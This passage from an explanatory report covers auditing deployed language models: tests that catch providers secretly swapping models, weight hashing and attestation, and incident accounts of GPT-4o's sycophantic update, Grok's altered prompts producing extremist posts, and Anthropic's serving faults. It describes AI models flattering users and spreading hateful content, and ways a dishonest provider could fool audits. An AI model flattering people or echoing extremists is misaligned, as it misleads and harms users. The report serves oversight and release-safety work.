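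A failure doesn't prove fraud, because honest providers may add their own system prompt, discourage repetition or change how randomly the software picks tokens. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by calculating how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusting for the provider's likely settings, and counting the answers that still look very surprising. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When Mei, Tian and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same range of settings, it had no power to detect a provider that swapped models for 10% of 200 short requests.

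Their own test did much better, but its power depended heavily on the substitute. These are the chances of catching a provider that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B but answers 10% of 200 requests with another model:

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Previous release, run by an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
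| Previous release, run by its developer | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, the test still caught at most 7% of long-answer swaps when the provider replaced a quarter of the answers and the auditor sent 400 requests. This is a serious weakness for anyone enforcing a freeze, because moving between neighbouring versions of one model should need approval.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, offer a cheaper method. They repeatedly ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour. Each model gives some answers more often than others, so the frequencies work as a fingerprint. An audit of 250 requests cost less than five cents and usually detected a complete swap among 16 models. But changing the settings sometimes made an unchanged model fail, and a dishonest provider could learn to recognise these questions and send only them to the genuine model. *Real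 Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to resold access to commercial models, warns that passing that test doesn't prove honest service either, since it covers only the sampled questions.

### Tampering and approval

Anyone who can read the weights file should use a hash to detect tampering. The hash would expose even a backdoor added after approval that no sample of answers would reveal. It would also change if someone harmlessly reordered the hidden units, but an operator has no good reason to do that to an approved file, so operators should investigate any mismatch. People without access to the file can use statistical tests instead, but these are weaker.

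Approving a model's behaviour requires testing that behaviour on the complete system people will use. Testers should use the same prompt, sampling rule and number format as in service, and repeat the tests at several batch sizes. They should concentrate on rare, dangerous situations and run each one many times. If a model takes a harmful action in 1% of runs of a scenario, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The approval should record the settings and the hashes of the weights and software, because the test results apply only to that combination.

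A regulator doesn't need exact repeatability to approve a model this way. Repeatability is most useful after an accident, when investigators want to replay what the model did. They can rely on the replay only if the system was already running deterministically at the time, so the operator has to accept the slowdown for every request that might later need investigating.

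## Changes around fixed language models in service

AI companies often change a model's prompt, settings and software, even when they leave the weights alone. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all published accounts of changes that went wrong. Most of these changes did not alter the weights, so a hash check on the weights would not have detected them.

### Pinned versions and signed weights

Companies that build products on someone else's model usually have their programs send requests to it through an API. Many AI companies let these customers pin a dated version, so that a new release doesn't replace it without warning. The AI company eventually retires that version, and customers then have to test their products on a newer one.

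People who use a chatbot's app mostly get whichever version the company is running that day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year. Each involved further training, but the model was still called GPT-4o.

Pinning also covers less than customers may expect. It fixes the weights used for a request, but the AI company still controls the chips and software that run them.

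Customers who download a model and run it themselves can control both. They can also check who published the model if the publisher signed the weights. A large model is usually split across many files, so the publisher can hash each file and sign the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. As with Windows programs, a signature doesn't stop anyone from running an altered copy on a computer that doesn't check signatures.

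Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the publisher encrypts the weights as well as signing them. The weights can't be decrypted until a server provides an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware, that it is running the expected software, so a thief who copied only the encrypted file couldn't run it. The publisher could also refuse to unlock the weights for a server whose software had changed, which would tie the model to one approved system.

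### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built the best-documented system of attested servers, for a different purpose. iPhones send some AI requests to data centres because the phone can't run a large enough model, and Apple wanted to show that nobody there could read them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in 2024, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Apple finishes a new version of the server software and publishes the hashes of all its code in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence.
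2. Each server starts through verified boot. It runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, and nobody can add more while it is running.
3. A phone with a request receives a short list of available servers, along with attestations of what each one is running.
4. The phone compares the attested hashes with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching entry can read it.
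5. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

If an engineer altered one server to save people's requests, its hashes would no longer match the log, and phones would send it nothing. To get around this, Apple would have to list the altered version publicly, where researchers could look for it.

The same checks prevent configuration drift in the server software. The servers have no remote login, so engineers can't change one by hand, even during an outage. The model files have the same protection against alteration as the code.

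But Apple still approves its own changes. The log lets outsiders see that the software has changed but doesn't let them refuse the new version. Apple promises to publish each version for inspection within 90 days of logging it, so a version could be in use for weeks before researchers can examine it. Apple publishes all the binaries but only part of the source code, so researchers can't rebuild the whole system as they can a Debian package.

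Some settings can change too. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on programs whose configuration can be updated while the server is running. How much such changes matter depends on what the settings control, as the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages showed.

### Similar systems in 2026

Apple extended the system to Google's data centres on 8 June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). These are harder for Apple to secure because it doesn't own the buildings and didn't design the chips, which come from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that it keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine it uses. For the components that could leak people's data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so an attacker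 would have to defeat more than one supplier's chip. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer.

Google's Private AI Compute has been harder for outsiders to check. When Google launched it in November 2025, the company said an external auditor had validated the design and deeper independent verification would come later. The auditor's page, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), describes reviews of selected parts of the system. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system of the same kind, calls Google's assurances difficult to verify.

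In September 2026 Google added memory that lasts between sessions and works across a person's devices, as Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced. The memory may be private, but it gives the system more mutable state. Attestation can confirm that the approved program is running, but saved data may later change how that program behaves.

Other companies are moving in the same direction. Meta extended its version, Private Processing, to its AI glasses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*). OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

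Miller also describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that uses only attested servers. Three providers are far too few to show whether attested servers leak more or less than others, but the case is a reminder that an attestation identifies the software without showing that it is safe.

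### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 did change the weights. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a new score to the model's reinforcement learning, based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

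The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those about behaviour, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, yet no test in its release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

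The trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Including more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began rolling everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

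OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. For some updates, volunteers would try the new version first. OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected a subtle effect, and it said it would now announce small updates too.

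### Grok's prompts

Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, went wrong several times in 2025 because of changes outside its weights. In February, users found an instruction for it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An engineer at xAI, which makes Grok, said that an employee had made the change and that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

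On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed the strange replies the same day. xAI did not say when it repaired the prompt.

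It already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the edit had bypassed it. It promised three remedies:

- **Publication.** Anyone would be able to read Grok's prompts and every later change to them on GitHub, a site for sharing code.
- **Compulsory review.** New checks would prevent employees from editing the prompt without a review.
- **Monitoring.** A team would watch for bad answers 24 hours a day.

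Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), at about 11 p.m. on 7 July engineers updated code that the chatbot depended on and accidentally restored instructions the company had stopped using. Under these instructions, Grok was not to worry about offending people and was to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it repeated the views of extremists who wrote to it. Similarly, at Knight Capital, a change elsewhere in the system reactivated Power Peg, an old feature that nobody had removed.

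xAI seems to have kept its promise to publish the prompts. Over the preceding holiday weekend, it had instructed Grok to assume the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and reporters could read both instructions. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought Grok's instructions and training had probably contributed to the posts. Lucas Hansen, of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new prompt can quickly change a model's behaviour without a full update.

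But the company blamed the old instructions, which arrived through a code change. It didn't say whether anyone had reviewed that change. If reviewers looked only at edits to the prompt, they would not have seen it.

xAI's monitoring was too slow. xAI says it saw bad answers on the morning of 8 July and started investigating immediately, but the update had been live for 16 hours before anyone switched Grok off. Afterwards the company deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

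The posts caused further trouble after the repair. Grok 4, a newer model, had no surname, so it searched the internet when people asked for one. It sometimes found the viral jokes about MechaHitler and used that name, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The company also said that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion. It then edited the prompt again, telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. In the surname case, Grok 4 had picked up an earlier model's behaviour through a web search, without anyone copying weights or prompts.

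### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of faults in its Claude models, one covering August and September 2025 and the other March and April 2026. None of the six faults they describe required a change to the weights.

| What changed | Effect | Dates | Days until fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing of requests | Some went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 |
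| A server setting | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Code that picks the next word | The likeliest word sometimes disappeared | Late August to 4 September 2025, or 12 September for Opus 3 | About 10 to 18 |
| Default amount of reasoning | Faster but less capable answers | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Handling of old reasoning | Forgetful and repetitive answers | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 |
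| The system prompt | Worse programming | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers then made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server. These figures come from *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of the company's account.

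The third fault came from a compiler. To pick the next word, Anthropic's software first has to find the most likely candidates, and it used a fast, approximate method to do this. The compiler sometimes translated that method incorrectly, and the most likely word was lost. If a model gave "Paris" a probability of 95%, for example, the software might have had to pick from the words that shared the other 5%. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

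Pinning a version wouldn't have protected customers from these faults. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists the API among the affected services. Customers of the same model had very different experiences depending on whose systems handled their requests. Companies that used Claude through Amazon's cloud were mostly spared, since at most 0.18% of their Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

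Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake (Anthropic, quoted in Willison 2025). The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic discovered the problems through user complaints. It then switched to an exact method for finding the most likely words, wrote more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the live service.

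The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and two related products, not the API, so customers who connected to the model directly and wrote their own instructions avoided them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the first fault came from a deliberate decision. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of ability. Users could raise the setting again, but most left it alone, and Anthropic reversed the decision after complaints.

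The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so Claude no longer had its earlier reasons for what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without finding the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find it.

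The third was an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

Users again noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it. The company began investigating in early March, but the complaints looked much like the usual variation in feedback, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected suggestions that it hadn't been open about the faults and pointed to its published account.

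### Which changes get tested

These companies test new weights more thoroughly than other changes. In 2025 OpenAI ran standard tests, expert reviews, safety tests and a small user trial before updating a model in ChatGPT. If the model might be among the most capable, it also tested for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Internal and outside testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour in such models and in risky new products. But the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress, until the GPT-4o episode led it to change this practice.

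Rules for prompts have developed mostly after accidents. Since April 2026 Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model that uses it, and to measure the effect of each line. Any change that might make the model less capable also gets a longer trial and a gradual release. These rules are much stricter than what xAI offered, which was essentially a promise that a colleague would read the edit. But Anthropic's rules are mainly meant to protect the quality of Claude's work, and a prompt could make the model less safe without changing its programming scores.

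Memory and tools are harder to cover because they can change without anyone at the company making an edit. OpenAI found that a user's saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse. Memories differ between users and change every day, so nobody can test them all in advance. Similarly, Grok 4's searches started returning jokes about MechaHitler without xAI having to change anything. A rule that requires tests after each edit would miss both cases, so companies also have to test the running service at regular intervals, with realistic memories and live tools.

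The companies also decide for themselves when a test result should stop a release. OpenAI was free to overrule its expert testers, and Anthropic to accept a small loss of ability in exchange for speed. A medical device company with a predetermined change control plan, by contrast, has to meet standards that the FDA has already accepted.

### The cost of keeping old versions

Customers who pin a version avoid unwanted changes but miss improvements. If OpenAI had let people pin the flattering version of GPT-4o, they could have kept it after the company withdrew it for everyone else. Some might well have done so, since people in the trial had liked it.

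Running many versions is expensive. If each one needs at least 16 chips in each of five regions, however few people use it, thirty old versions would occupy at least 2,400 chips. Engineers also have to check that every change to the shared software works with every version. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip, so with ten versions it would have 30 combinations to check.

Faults at Anthropic show that an old model version can deteriorate without any change to its weights, because engineers adapt everything around it to newer models. The compiler problem affected Opus 3 after Anthropic had released Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic fixed it for Opus 3 eight days later than for Haiku 3.5. In 2026, Anthropic added the word limit because its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much, but the limit also made Opus 4.6 worse at programming. Anthropic now tells its engineers to apply changes meant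 for one model only to that model.

Retiring old versions avoids this work, but people get used to a particular model and may object when it disappears. OpenAI acknowledges that many people now rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A sudden change in its manner could upset them even if the new model scores better on every test.

Complaints aren't always a good reason to bring a version back. After xAI repaired Grok, some users complained that the company had lobotomised it and asked for MechaHitler to return. But the Claude Code users who complained in 2026 were right, despite what Anthropic's tests had shown. Companies should take complaints seriously as evidence, particularly when many people report the same loss, and give customers enough notice to compare the old version with its replacement.

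A company also has a safety reason to keep at least one earlier model version ready to run, even if customers can't choose it. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within about a day because it still had the previous version. Airbus could similarly return thousands of aircraft to older software over a weekend.
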